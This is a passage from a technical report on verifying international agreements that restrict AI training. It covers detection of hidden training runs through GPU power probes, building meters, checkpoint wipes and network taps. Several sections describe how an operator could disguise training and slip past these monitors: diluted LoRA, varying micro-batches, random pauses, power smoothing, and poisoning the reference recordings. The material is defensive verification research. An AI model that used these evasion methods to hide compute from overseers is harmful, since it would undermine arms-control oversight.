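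All machines that can exchange data have to be wiped together, since otherwise the operator could move a checkpoint between them. Network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it. The wiping software must itself occupy a small part of each machine's memory. Amodo expects to keep that part below one gigabyte, which is far too little to hold a large model.

Wipes would make the taps more useful. After a complete wipe, the operator could continue a covert run only by bringing its checkpoint back in from outside. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, at least 810 gigabytes would have to cross the tapped link, and the verifier would hold hashes of all of it. The operator could disguise the checkpoint as an ordinary file, but would have to produce that file if the verifier sampled one of its hashes. If the verifier ordered wipes at unpredictable times between visits,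 the operator would have to smuggle the checkpoint back in after each one. Between wipes, the run could still continue without sending anything across the link.

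## Experiments that detect training from the current a GPU draws

A training run that stays inside the building may send nothing across a tapped link, but it still needs electricity. In 2026, three studies tested whether electrical readings from a GPU can reveal training, even when someone has disguised it. All three ran real workloads on real GPUs in test or rented machines, but nobody has tried these methods in a data center whose operator had a reason to hide training.

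### What training looks like in the current

Each training step has three phases. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of examples through the model to get its outputs. In the backward pass, it works back through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much computation. It then updates the parameters. Inference uses only forward passes.

The update is the easiest phase to recognize. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the current stays fairly flat during the forward and backward passes, then dips briefly and deeply during the update. The dip probably occurs because the GPU spends most of the update moving numbers in and out of memory, which draws less current than multiplying them. The phases differ most at frequencies below 200 Hz.

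The overall load on the chip is a poorer guide, because some inference works a GPU as hard as training does. The GPU calculates at full speed while a chatbot reads a long prompt, but mostly waits for memory while the chatbot writes its answer. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested 286 settings of non-training work on one type of GPU. In 101 of them, the ratio of calculation to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore rely heavily on how the readings change over time.

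Rahman and Tajdari also point to a physical limit on how well an operator can disguise training. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much energy as inference because it requires a backward pass. An operator can spread this energy use out or train less, but can't avoid the extra energy for whatever training they do. This helps a verifier only if they know how much text the GPU should have processed.

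### Why the verifier would want its own probe

NVIDIA's GPUs already report their power draw, temperature and memory use, at no extra cost. But the operator controls the software that reads these values. As Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could make up the readings, or replay readings from a permitted job while running a forbidden one. No improvement in how the readings are analyzed would reveal either deception.

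Rahman and Tajdari, who used the chips' own readings, acknowledge that their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering, signs them on their way to the verifier, and runs only approved monitoring software. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes instead that a resourceful operator can tamper with the GPU, and looks for timing and memory signals that would survive tampering.

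Protecting the readings inside the chip would be hard. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security hardware. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate sensor can go onto existing machines, and its designers can put security ahead of speed.

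Even untampered power readings have gaps. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023), a study of more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs, found that the built-in sensors on the A100 and H100 sample power only 25% of the time, so the readings miss any brief event that occurs during the other 75%.

The alternative is for the verifier to use its own probe, a coil clamped around the GPU's power cable. As long as nobody touches the probe, the operator can change what it records only by changing what the GPU does. Someone would have to install the probe, protect it and probably watch it. A sensor this fast also raises secrecy problems that slow power meters mostly avoid. The probes in these experiments respond only to changes in current, so they can't measure how much energy a GPU has used.

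Rahman and Tajdari's own data show why an outside measurement is useful. They ran 49 workloads on a desktop computer and compared the GPU's reported power with the reading from a smart plug at the wall. For ordinary jobs, the two rose and fell together. But some of the disguises put a heavy load on the computer's main processor, so the rest of the machine drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The smart plug recorded this extra power, which the GPU's readings missed.

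### Learning what training looks like

One way to detect training is to use a classifier, a program that learns from many labelled examples of training and other work to tell the two apart in new recordings. The verifier can build the classifier on its own machines, then apply it to readings from the operator's.

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data center model. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The chips reported nine values once a second. Given 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a GPU was training. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training.

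The classifier's accuracy on undisguised work also stayed above 99% when the researchers tested it on a type of GPU they had left out of the examples.

In each of five rounds, the researchers then invented new ways to disguise training, measured how well the existing classifier detected them, and retrained it on the new examples. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing training with inference. Once the classifier had been retrained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

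In a more revealing test, the researchers withheld one family at a time and trained the classifier on the rest. The classifier still caught more than 90% of the withheld training in 15 of the 20 families. Its detection rate was lowest, at 42.6%, for a family that combined inference with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original parameters unchanged. The researchers designed that disguise knowing fully how the previous classifier worked. Before retraining, disguises of this kind escaped detection up to 94% of the time.

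Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favors the verifier. That seems right for disguises the verifier has seen, but an operator with a working disguise has no reason to give the verifier an example. The result is also a reason to keep the classifier secret, which may be difficult under an agreement whose parties want to inspect each other's equipment.

**A probe on the power cable.** Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe to the power cable of a single H200, another NVIDIA data center GPU, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time, at about ten million samples a second. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, ten for each job. The jobs included inference and three kinds of training on 17 openly available models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI.

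Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before. Always answering "training" would have scored 55%. The classifier used only the shape of the current signal, such as how strong each frequency was and how often the signal repeated, and ignored the size of the current. With far fewer samples, about 38,000 a second, accuracy was still 95%, so a verifier might manage with much cheaper recorders. However, the inference recordings covered only the reading of prompts, not the writing of answers.

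Another 680 recordings captured training under four disguises: a divided update, throttling, dilution with inference, and diluted LoRA. A classifier was tested on each disguise after learning from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under each of the first three disguises, but somewhere between 48% and 88% under diluted LoRA. In the diluted LoRA recordings, the update lasted only about a twentieth of a second, so it barely affected measures calculated over the full five seconds.

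Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches for the brief dip, which raised detection of diluted LoRA to at least 98%. They designed the rule after seeing which disguise got through, so this result doesn't show whether it would catch a new one. They set the rule to cause no false alarms on the original recordings, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

The disguises reduced the speed of training by 28.1% to 69.3% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp published figures, so a run that needs 90 days would take between 125 and 293. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had suggested that making training about 20% slower might be enough to pass it off as inference, a slowdown a state could tolerate. The measured slowdowns are larger, though a state with twice as many chips could still make up for much of the lost speed. By comparison,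 stopping a run for two days of inspection in every thirty reduces its average speed by only 7%.

Diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best, is also the least suited to the runs that would be most important to stop under an agreement. LoRA changes a small part of what a model has learned, whereas training a new frontier model adjusts all of its parameters. The disguise would matter more if the agreement also restricted adapting existing models.

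### Learning what declared work looks like

The other method needs no examples of training. *Mechanisms to Verify* includes it among its proposals and gives reasons to doubt that a classifier built elsewhere would work against a capable state, because the operator's software and models could differ from the verifier's and the operator can run any code it likes. Under the proposal, inspectors would get temporary access to the code and record the GPU's electrical signature during permitted work. After they leave, an instrument would check whether the readings still match that signature.

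This works well with occasional visits, because the sensitive access happens while inspectors are there. They might not even need to see secret data. A GPU probably draws current in much the same way whether the model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator could give the model harmless questions during the recording. But inspectors would have to be sure they were seeing the real code, and they would have to return whenever the operator introduced a new kind of work.

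*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested such a signature check with a probe on one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of data. The declared workloads were reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. The model had only 168 million parameters.

The check works as follows:

1. The program divides the recorded current into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers, similar to the ones Gargiulo and Kulp used.
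2. It learns from windows of declared work only. To score a new window, it measures how few random cuts would separate that window from the others. Unusual windows separate quickly and score high.
3. A second set of recordings of declared work fixes the threshold, at the score that only 5% of those windows exceed.
4. During monitoring, a new window begins every second. The alarm sounds when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

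In the main test, declared inference alternated with 192 hidden episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Kimpson excluded four episodes that the recording had cut short, and the monitor caught the other 188. An alarm was already sounding when 47 of these began, but Kimpson counted them as caught because the monitor flagged few of the windows between episodes. The median detection delay for the remaining 141 was 3.0 seconds.

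The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, though the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. There were no false alarms in those 28 minutes, when the GPU was writing answers, but so short a test can't rule out a rate as high as 6.3 an hour. The test day included no declared reading of prompts.

In separate recordings, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows under each of five disguises. The hardest case was training that ran alongside inference on the same GPU, using the capacity inference left spare. The check flagged every window of it, but the lowest score was 0.658, close to the threshold of 0.629. With a different sample from the same calibration recordings, the threshold could have been as high as 0.641. Kimpson did not try adjusting the training to bring its scores below the threshold.

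### The two methods on the same recordings

Kimpson also ran several classifiers on these recordings. The table shows their results on the hardest hidden run and on declared work that consisted of reading prompts.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training caught | Prompt reading wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Declared work on the monitored GPU | 100% | 0.6% |
| Classifier | Declared work, training and other disguises on the monitored GPU | 100% | 4% |
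| Classifier built to Gargiulo and Kulp's design | Separate recordings of single jobs on the monitored GPU | 0.6% | 100% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, without disguises | Their own recordings | 0% | 2.4% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, with disguises | Their own recordings | 100% | 100% |

The top two detectors were built using those recordings of prompt reading, so their low false-flag rates overstate how well they work. Both still did well because they were trained on the operator's actual workload. The classifier in the second row also caught all 188 episodes, but it raised three false alarms in the 28 minutes of answer writing.

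The classifier in the third row failed because its training data included none of this operator's declared work. Unfamiliar chips don't explain the failure, since the training data came from the same GPU and the same probe. The last two rows need more caution because Kimpson sampled and filtered the current differently from Gargiulo and Kulp, but they still show the trouble with using a classifier built elsewhere. One version missed the hidden training completely, while the other would have raised a false alarm every time a user sent a long prompt. The verifier could not tell from the classifiers alone which result to expect.

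A classifier's alarm means that the GPU seems to be training, while an alarm from the signature check means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work unrelated to AI, the signature check was in alarm 99.8% of the time and the classifier raised no alarm. The signature check's alarms were correct, because an agreement of this kind would require the operator to declare all work.

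Neither alarm proves that anyone trained a model. A GPU can calculate an update and then discard it, and the signature check flagged every window of a run that did this. Kimpson and colleagues found the same ambiguity in simulations of a building-level meter. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

The signature check seems the better choice against an adversary that invents its own disguises, because the verifier doesn't have to anticipate them. But it requires a complete list of permitted work. In the experiment, a single detector learned all three kinds of declared work, so a verifier would not need one for each. A company that serves dozens of models and updates them often would still need many recordings, and nobody has measured how that would affect accuracy or cost.

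### When the reference recording is wrong

The signature check depends on a reference, the set of recordings that define declared work. The program learns from one part of the reference, and another part sets the threshold. Both parts come from the operator's own chips, so a dishonest operator could manipulate them. Honest mistakes can do as much damage. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which the monitor raises alarms on declared work, from silent ones, in which it misses hidden training.

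Inspectors might record the GPU writing answers but forget to record it idle. When Kimpson left idle time and prompt reading out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Such a monitor is useless, but the inspectors will soon notice and can make a new recording.

If they leave idle time out of the examples but include it when they set the threshold, idle windows score high because they differ from the examples, and the threshold rises from 0.629 to 0.786. In Kimpson's test, this monitor missed all 188 episodes and every window of training that ran beside inference, and it raised no alarms on declared work. Nobody had cheated to cause this failure, and the verifier would have seen no alarms and a GPU that seemed to be keeping the agreement.

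An operator could produce the same result on purpose by training while the inspectors record. Kimpson simulated this by mixing windows of training into the reference. Adding 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows of threshold recordings (about 28 minutes) hid the run that the check had detected by the narrowest margin. Training among the examples also hid runs, though the amount needed varied. When it made up 7% of the examples, the check missed a separate run that retrained the whole model but still detected all LoRA training. The share had to reach 60% to hide the run beside inference.

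**Control tests.** The verifier can test a monitor by having the GPU run a known training workload. The properly calibrated monitor flagged all of this work, while the one with the idle-time mistake flagged 0.17%, so a single control test would have exposed the mistake.

The same test would not have exposed the 90 seconds of training in the threshold recordings. That monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, which scores well above the raised threshold, but it missed the training beside inference, which scored just below it. Passing a control test is therefore little evidence that a monitor would catch work that looks more like the declared work than the control does. Inspectors would need controls as well disguised as anything the operator might run, so they would again have to anticipate disguises, which the signature check was supposed to make unnecessary.

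The operator controls the GPU's software, so inspectors would probably have to be present for a control test, which they could run at the start and end of each visit. If a monitor passed on 2 January and failed on 1 February, they would not know when it had stopped working, so a lack of alerts between those dates would be weak evidence that no training had occurred.

Kimpson also advises inspectors to witness the recording of the reference under conditions in which the operator cannot train, and to spread the recording over several days. A monitor using a reference taken from about four minutes of one day's work flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the run the reference came from. Finally, Kimpson advises inspectors to test the monitor on declared work that they kept out of the reference, to find out whether the reference is missing anything.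 The central difficulty also arises in arms control, where some methods of verifying warheads compare each one with a template and the hard part is showing that the template is genuine.

### From one GPU to a server hall

Both studies that used a probe measured one H200 card at a time. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has about 2,400 times as many parameters as Kimpson's model, and it took thousands of GPUs to train it. The data that GPUs exchange during such large runs might make them easier to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised training on machines with up to eight GPUs and caught at least 99.6% of it. But they relied on the chips' own readings, which include data traffic, and no one has run the same test with probes on power cables.

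Operators who adapt to the detector are a bigger uncertainty. Kimpson's disguises were fixed in advance and did not include diluted LoRA, which was the hardest to detect in the other two studies. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises. Only Rahman and Tajdari let the evader study the detector, and their detection rates were lowest in those tests. They also used only standard AI software. An operator that wrote its own low-level GPU code could control the current more finely, and a state would have months to practise on its own chips with its own copy of the probe.

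The probe misses the current that reaches the card through its motherboard slot. Kimpson's recorder also had no filter for very fast signals, so these may have distorted the recordings made while the GPU was idle. Because those recordings helped set the threshold, a different recorder might give different results.

A verifier that wanted this kind of evidence for a whole data center might need a probe on every GPU. At Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per sample, one probe produces nearly a terabyte in 28 days, so 100,000 of them would produce about 97 petabytes. Keeping only the 25 four-byte numbers for each window would cut this to about 24 terabytes, but inspectors could not later search the original signal for something new. Baker and colleagues estimate that covering the world's data center AI chips this closely could take millions of sensors. They suggest one per rack as a cheaper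 option, if the verifier can accept larger errors. A probe on a rack's supply would record the combined current of dozens of GPUs, and none of the three studies tested whether hidden training would still be detectable.

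## Simulations that detect training from a building's power meter

A verifier could meter the cables that feed whole racks or buildings instead of clamping a probe to every GPU. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a Meta data center with 83,000 GPUs, 36 to a rack, in five buildings that receive their power through 60 main switchboards. A verifier would need 83,000 probes to cover every GPU separately, about 2,300 meters to cover every rack, or 60 meters to cover every switchboard.

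That many meters would be fairly easy to install and guard. They could stay out of the server halls, where technicians open racks every day, and each could have its own camera.

The verifier loses detail. Each switchboard feeds about 1,400 GPUs along with network equipment, storage and cooling, and the meter records only the total. The power supplies between the GPUs and the meter blur fast changes, and a meter that takes ten readings a second is about a million times slower than Gargiulo and Kulp's probe. It would miss the brief dip they used to recognize training.

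Adding up the power use of thousands of GPUs does make the synchronized fluctuations of training stand out, though. If 10,000 GPUs each fluctuate by 10 watts independently, most of the fluctuations cancel and the total varies by only about 1,000 watts. If they all rise and fall together, as in training, the total varies by 100,000 watts. Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector that looks for these synchronized fluctuations and tested it on simulated data centers.

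### The line in the spectrum

A power spectrum sorts the fluctuations in a recording by how often they repeat. A training run that takes one step per second produces a narrow peak, called a line, at 1 Hz (one cycle per second). Inference produces fluctuations across a wide range of frequencies.

Recordings from real data centers contain such a rhythm. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA (2025) published readings from a large training job on H100 GPUs, in which most of the variation repeated between 0.2 and 3 times a second. They say a GPU can draw close to its maximum power while computing and close to its idle power while exchanging results. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) also shows recordings made during large-scale training, and notes that faster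 fluctuations, at 5 to 30 times a second, can occur on top of the slow cycle.

Companies rarely release power-meter recordings. Kimpson's team took the training part of its simulation from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies how AI data centers disturb the grid. Each simulated training run completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps per second. The GPUs compute for 55% to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% while they exchange results.

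In every simulated building, one main job has 90% of the computing power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The main job is either a training run or the declared inference, and the detector has to identify which from a five-minute recording.

The line is harder to find because its frequency shifts as a training run speeds up and slows down. One overheating chip or congested cable can slow the whole run by tens of percent for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and his co-authors therefore added a slow drift to Ko and Zhu's model.

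### Following a line that moves

Engineers developed methods for tracking a wandering tone in passive sonar, and physicists have since used them to search for gravitational waves. Kimpson and colleagues adapted one of these methods, called Viterbi tracking, to power readings:

1. The program cuts the five minutes into 36 frames of 16 seconds each, with each frame overlapping half of the next.
2. It calculates the spectrum of each frame between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz and divides it into 23 narrow bins, each a sixteenth of a hertz wide.
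3. It compares the strength of each bin with the median bin in the same frame. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the bin's contrast.
4. It searches for the path through the frames, one bin per frame, that collects the most contrast without jumping around too much.

The score is the average contrast along the best path, minus a penalty for every change of frequency:

*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) − *λ* Σ |*k*ⱼ − *k*ⱼ₋₁| ]

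Here *V* is the score, *N* is the number of frames and *j* is the frame number. The path is in bin number *k*ⱼ in frame *j*, and *L*(*j*, *k*ⱼ) is that bin's contrast. The penalty for moving by one bin is *λ*, which the team set to 1. The first sum covers all the frames, and the second covers all but the first. "Max" means the largest value that any path can reach.

Suppose a line is 20 times as strong as the median bin. Its contrast is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. If the line moves by one bin every fourth frame, a path that follows it loses about 0.25 per frame on average and scores about 2.75. In one example of pure inference, the best path consisted of random bumps and scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

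For each bin, the program keeps only the best path leading there and extends it into the next frame. This takes fewer than 20,000 comparisons, even though there are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths.

The team set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a main training run would exceed it. At that setting, the tracker detected every undisguised run with little or moderate drift, and 96% of those with the most drift they tried. A simpler test that looked for a line at a fixed frequency caught 98% of the runs that didn't drift but only 23% of those with moderate drift. An idealized test, given the average spectrum of each kind of recording, caught every run, so a better test could improve only slightly on the tracker on simulated data when the operator is honest.

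To set the threshold for a real building, a verifier would need recordings made when it was sure that nobody was running a large training job. It would again face the problem of getting a trustworthy reference from an operator who might be dishonest.

### How fast the meter must be

The meter caught at least 90% of undisguised runs only if it took two or more readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging each reading over a full second was about as bad, because when power rises and falls once a second, every one-second average is nearly the same.

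At two readings a second, any rhythm faster than 1 Hz shows up at a false, lower frequency. That rate is enough in the simulation only because the simulated meter doesn't filter out these false signals, so the tracker can still find them. Many real meters do filter them out. A meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range, so ten readings a second leaves a comfortable margin.

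Most instruments already in data centers are too slow. Ardestani and colleagues describe two kinds of measurement at Meta, and Choukse and colleagues report how often utilities compare planned and actual power use. Chatterjee (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, lists the faster instruments that engineers use to study grid disturbances.

| Measurement | What it records | Fast enough? |
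|---|---|---|
| Power supplies in Meta's racks | A one-second average, logged every few seconds | No |
| Meta's program for preventing overloads | One reading a second, averaged over seven seconds | No |
| Utilities' checks on planned use | Use over 5 to 15 minutes | No |
| Phasor measurement units on the grid | 30, 60 or 120 reports a second | Yes |
| Waveform recorders | Thousands of samples a second | Yes |

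A verifier therefore couldn't rely on old billing data or an operator's logs, but it could buy suitable equipment. Fast instruments may also become more common at data centers for reasons unrelated to arms control. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grid, issued an alert about the risks from large computing loads, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). Its recommended actions include high-resolution recording of faults, according to Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors*. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) notes that these actions are not mandatory.

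Even then, a fault recorder would help a verifier only if it recorded continuously, and the verifier would have to trust whoever owned it.

### Eight disguises

Kimpson and colleagues next gave the operator full knowledge of the detector, including its threshold, and tried eight disguises at 46 settings in all. The operator could insert random pauses between steps, let the pace drift, shift the timing of individual steps, or move the pace toward the edge of the search range. It could also soften the change between phases, fill the low-power phase with dummy work, reduce the run's share of the building's power, or vary the amount of work in each step.

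Seven of the eight methods hid many runs from the fixed-frequency tests, but the tracker detected at least 95% of runs at 43 of the 46 settings. Random pauses hid at most 24% of the five-minute windows, and at that setting training took 159% longer, so a run that needs 90 days would need about 233.

The test that reduced the main run's share of the power doesn't show how well a run would hide under extra inference, because the team gave the difference to the smaller training jobs, which have lines of their own. In a separate test without those jobs, detectors that combined the tracking score with other features still caught every run that shared its meter equally with unrelated work.

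**Varying the work per step** was the only disguise that hid most windows. GPUs often process several small batches of examples, called micro-batches, before they exchange results. The simulated honest run always uses eight per step. In a disguised run, the number changes from step to step, so the steps vary in length and lose their regular rhythm. The GPUs never sit idle, so they process as much text per day as in the honest run.

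The team tried two versions. In the first, about a tenth of the steps contained 64 or more micro-batches, and the average per step rose from 8 to 25. This version hid 55% of windows. The second kept the average at 8 and hid 73%.

The disguise makes the model learn less from the same text. Using more micro-batches in one step gives a better estimate of how to change the parameters, but with diminishing returns. A standard formula puts the progress from a step at *B*/(*B* + *S*) of what a perfect estimate would achieve, where *B* is the number of micro-batches and *S*, the noise scale, reflects how much the estimates vary from one micro-batch to the next. In the team's experiment, *S* was about 14, so a step with 8 micro-batches makes 36% of the ideal progress and one with 64 makes 82%. Eight times the work therefore brings only a little over twice the progress.

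To measure how much extra computing the disguises required, the team trained a language model with 30 million parameters on a single GPU. The version that hid 55% of windows needed 267% more computing to reach the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The version that hid 73% needed 93% more. Tuning the training settings separately for the honest and disguised runs lowered the 93% figure only to 81%.

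A disguise that adds 93% to training time would stretch a 90-day run to about 174 days, unless the operator used nearly twice as many chips. Stopping for inspections adds only about 7%, so a meter that forced the operator to use this disguise would greatly increase the time or chips needed to cheat.

It is much less certain that a frontier model would have the same overhead. For the version with the longer steps, the formula predicted an overhead of 163%, but the measured figure was 267%. The formula also predicts that the overhead falls as the noise scale rises, from 184% at *S* = 8 to 53% at *S* = 128. An operator training a model with a high noise scale could therefore have a lower overhead, and might find a pattern of steps that adds less than the two the team tried.

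### A day of readings

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so if the verifier treated every alarm as a violation, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day from each meter. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the windows into a single running total.

For each new window, the program finds *p*, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent windows that scored at least as high. It then multiplies the total by 1/(2√*p*). A window in the top 1% multiplies the total by 5, while an average one multiplies it by about 0.7. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so five consecutive windows in the top 1% would be enough. In theory, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1% no matter how long the verifier watches, as long as innocent windows are independent of one another. The program raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a main training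 run.

Within six hours, the combined test detected every run that used the first version of the work-varying disguise, which had longer steps. Against the second version, it detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day.

For the remaining 13% (25 of the 200 simulated runs), the total did not tend to grow, so the verifier would have little chance of catching them even if the meter ran for the full 28 days between inspections. The hardest runs to detect took between about 0.9 and 1.3 steps per second.

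An operator that knows this could choose a pace in that range. The simulated runs had random paces, and about two-fifths of them should have fallen in the range. If all the runs that escaped detection were among those, an operator that always chose a pace in the range would escape about one time in three. The 87% therefore seems too high an estimate of how often the test would catch a well-informed operator.

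When the program added up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, it detected the second version in 36% of windows, up from 28%. The team did not repeat the day-long test with that method.

### Harmless loads that look like training

The tracker detects a rhythm, whatever causes it. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that were not real training:

- a run that calculated every update and then discarded it
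- a run that calculated how the parameters should change but never updated them
- a program unrelated to AI with a similar cycle
- a power controller that kept switching between two levels
- inference in which the requests arrived in regular waves

The verifier had three more elaborate detectors, each of which separated ordinary training from ordinary inference perfectly. All three flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each of these loads.

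An honest operator whose equipment happens to draw power in a rhythm similar to training is a greater worry than a deliberate fake, because an operator that wants to hide training has no reason to imitate it. In measurements of a single A100 GPU, the GPU's own power-management system produced a component at 0.31 to 0.45 Hz in its power draw whenever the load varied. Servers that only read long prompts, or that evaluate a model on thousands of test questions, may also repeat the same work at regular intervals.

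Physicists who search for gravitational waves list the frequencies of noise from their own instruments and discard signals that match. A verifier could do the same for each building, but it would need access to study the hardware, and an operator that knew the list could train at one of the excluded frequencies.

Training might be easier to distinguish from GPU power controllers in a large data center, because controllers on thousands of GPUs would drift out of step and much of their combined effect would cancel. A verifier with 60 switchboard meters could also check whether the same wandering line appears on many of them, as it should if one large run spans the building. The simulations used only one meter, so this remains to be tested.

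### Runs the tracker isn't looking for

The tracker may miss some large training runs because their steps are too slow. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives typical step times of one to ten seconds, or 0.1 to 1 Hz, but the tracker searches only down to 0.3 Hz. In the Llama 3.1 example, the GPUs exchange results every 6.2 seconds, so the line is at 0.16 Hz. Weaker lines at multiples of that frequency would fall inside the search range, but Kimpson's team did not test whether the tracker would find them.

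The team argues that deliberately slowing the rhythm would be inefficient, because each step would need a larger batch. But an operator whose steps are already that long would lose no efficiency. The remedy is to search lower frequencies using longer frames. A six-second cycle repeats fewer than three times in a 16-second frame, so frames of a minute or more would be better.

Permitted training is harder to deal with. An agreement might allow fine-tuning, or training below a certain size, and these runs also produce lines. The simulations included a little permitted training in the background, but a building with several medium-sized permitted runs would set off the detector constantly. To tell whether a run exceeded the permitted size, the verifier would have to estimate how much computing it used, and total energy sets only a loose limit on that.

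The tracker also assumes that the GPUs work in step. With a method like DiLoCo, groups of GPUs rarely synchronize, so their rhythms may drift apart and partly cancel at a building's meter. A meter on each group's supply might still detect the rhythm within the group. Kimpson and colleagues tested a run with heavy drift and slipping steps, and their three elaborate detectors detected training in 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings.

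Concerns about the grid may push developers in the same direction. Choukse and colleagues want developers to explore less synchronized training because the swings in power could damage generators. *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes a milder measure, delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds so that their swings partly cancel. This would weaken the signal at any meter that covers several jobs.

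All the detection results depend on how closely the simulated buildings resemble real ones. The training model uses published measurements, but the team built the inference model from descriptions of how serving software works and has not compared it with real readings. The team plans to test the detector on a group of GPUs with an outside meter but does not yet have the hardware.

### Batteries, capacitors and dummy work

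An operator could also smooth the power draw at the meter without changing the training schedule or slowing training. A battery or capacitor would charge while the GPUs exchange results and discharge while they compute, so the meter's reading would stay nearly flat.

Operators have an innocent reason to do this. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates that the power draw of 100,000 GPUs could swing by 66.7 megawatts. A utility may therefore limit how much a customer's power use varies at sensitive frequencies. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a limit covering 0.1 to 20 Hz, which includes every frequency the tracker searches. A utility might thus require an operator to remove the signal that a verifier needs.

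Power smoothing is quickly becoming a standard feature. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, the power supplies of the GB300, a rack system introduced in 2025, contain capacitors that store 65 joules per GPU. In a test while training a language model, they largely eliminated variations in the rack's power draw and cut its peak demand by 30%. NVIDIA was also adding them to the older GB200. Its June 2026 datasheet for its next system, Vera Rubin, lists rack-level capacitors for the same purpose.

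Storing 65 joules per GPU is about enough to smooth the power draw of a one-second training step. Suppose a GPU draws 1,000 watts while computing, which takes 0.7 seconds, and 700 watts for the rest of the step. Its average is 910 watts, so the capacitor has to supply the extra 90 watts for 0.7 seconds, or 63 joules. A similar step lasting 6.2 seconds would need about 390 joules, and a larger drop in power would also need more. Runs with long steps would therefore still produce a regular pattern in the meter's readings unless the operator added batteries. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* reports that xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis uses Tesla's Megapack batteries.

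Other methods smooth power use without storing energy. The GB200 can hold a GPU's power above a chosen floor by burning energy when the GPU has too little work. In a simulation by Choukse's team, this used 10.5% more energy, and the chip's limits still allowed swings of at least 20% of its rated power. Microsoft's Firefly program fills the dips with dummy calculations and slows training by less than 5%.

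Meta went further on a working cluster, with a program that runs dummy calculations in the background on every GPU and backs off when real work needs the chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses across a whole region's cluster, with less than a 3% effect on performance. An operator can switch it on with a single setting.

This result is hard to reconcile with the simulations, in which filling the low-power phase with dummy work never hid a run from the tracker. The two teams may have used different standards. Meta's engineers wanted swings small enough for the grid, whereas the tracker can find a line that is weak in absolute terms if the rest of the spectrum is quiet. Running the tracker on Meta's smoothed recordings would show whether the smoothing hides a run. Until someone does, the possibility that a widely available program defeats the meter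 with little extra computing is a more serious problem than the disguise that needs 93% more computing.

Kimpson and colleagues have a good reply to the concern that batteries and capacitors could hide training by flattening the load. The verifier can put a meter between the storage and the GPUs, where the power still swings, or on the storage itself. To flatten the load, a battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps, so its own current varies at the same frequency.

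This is practical for a large battery beside the building. It is harder inside a rack, where NVIDIA puts its capacitors and where Choukse's team thinks storage works best. If the storage is in the racks at a site like Meta's, the verifier would need to install some 2,300 meters there instead of 60 at the switchboards, and each would need protection from the technicians who work there.

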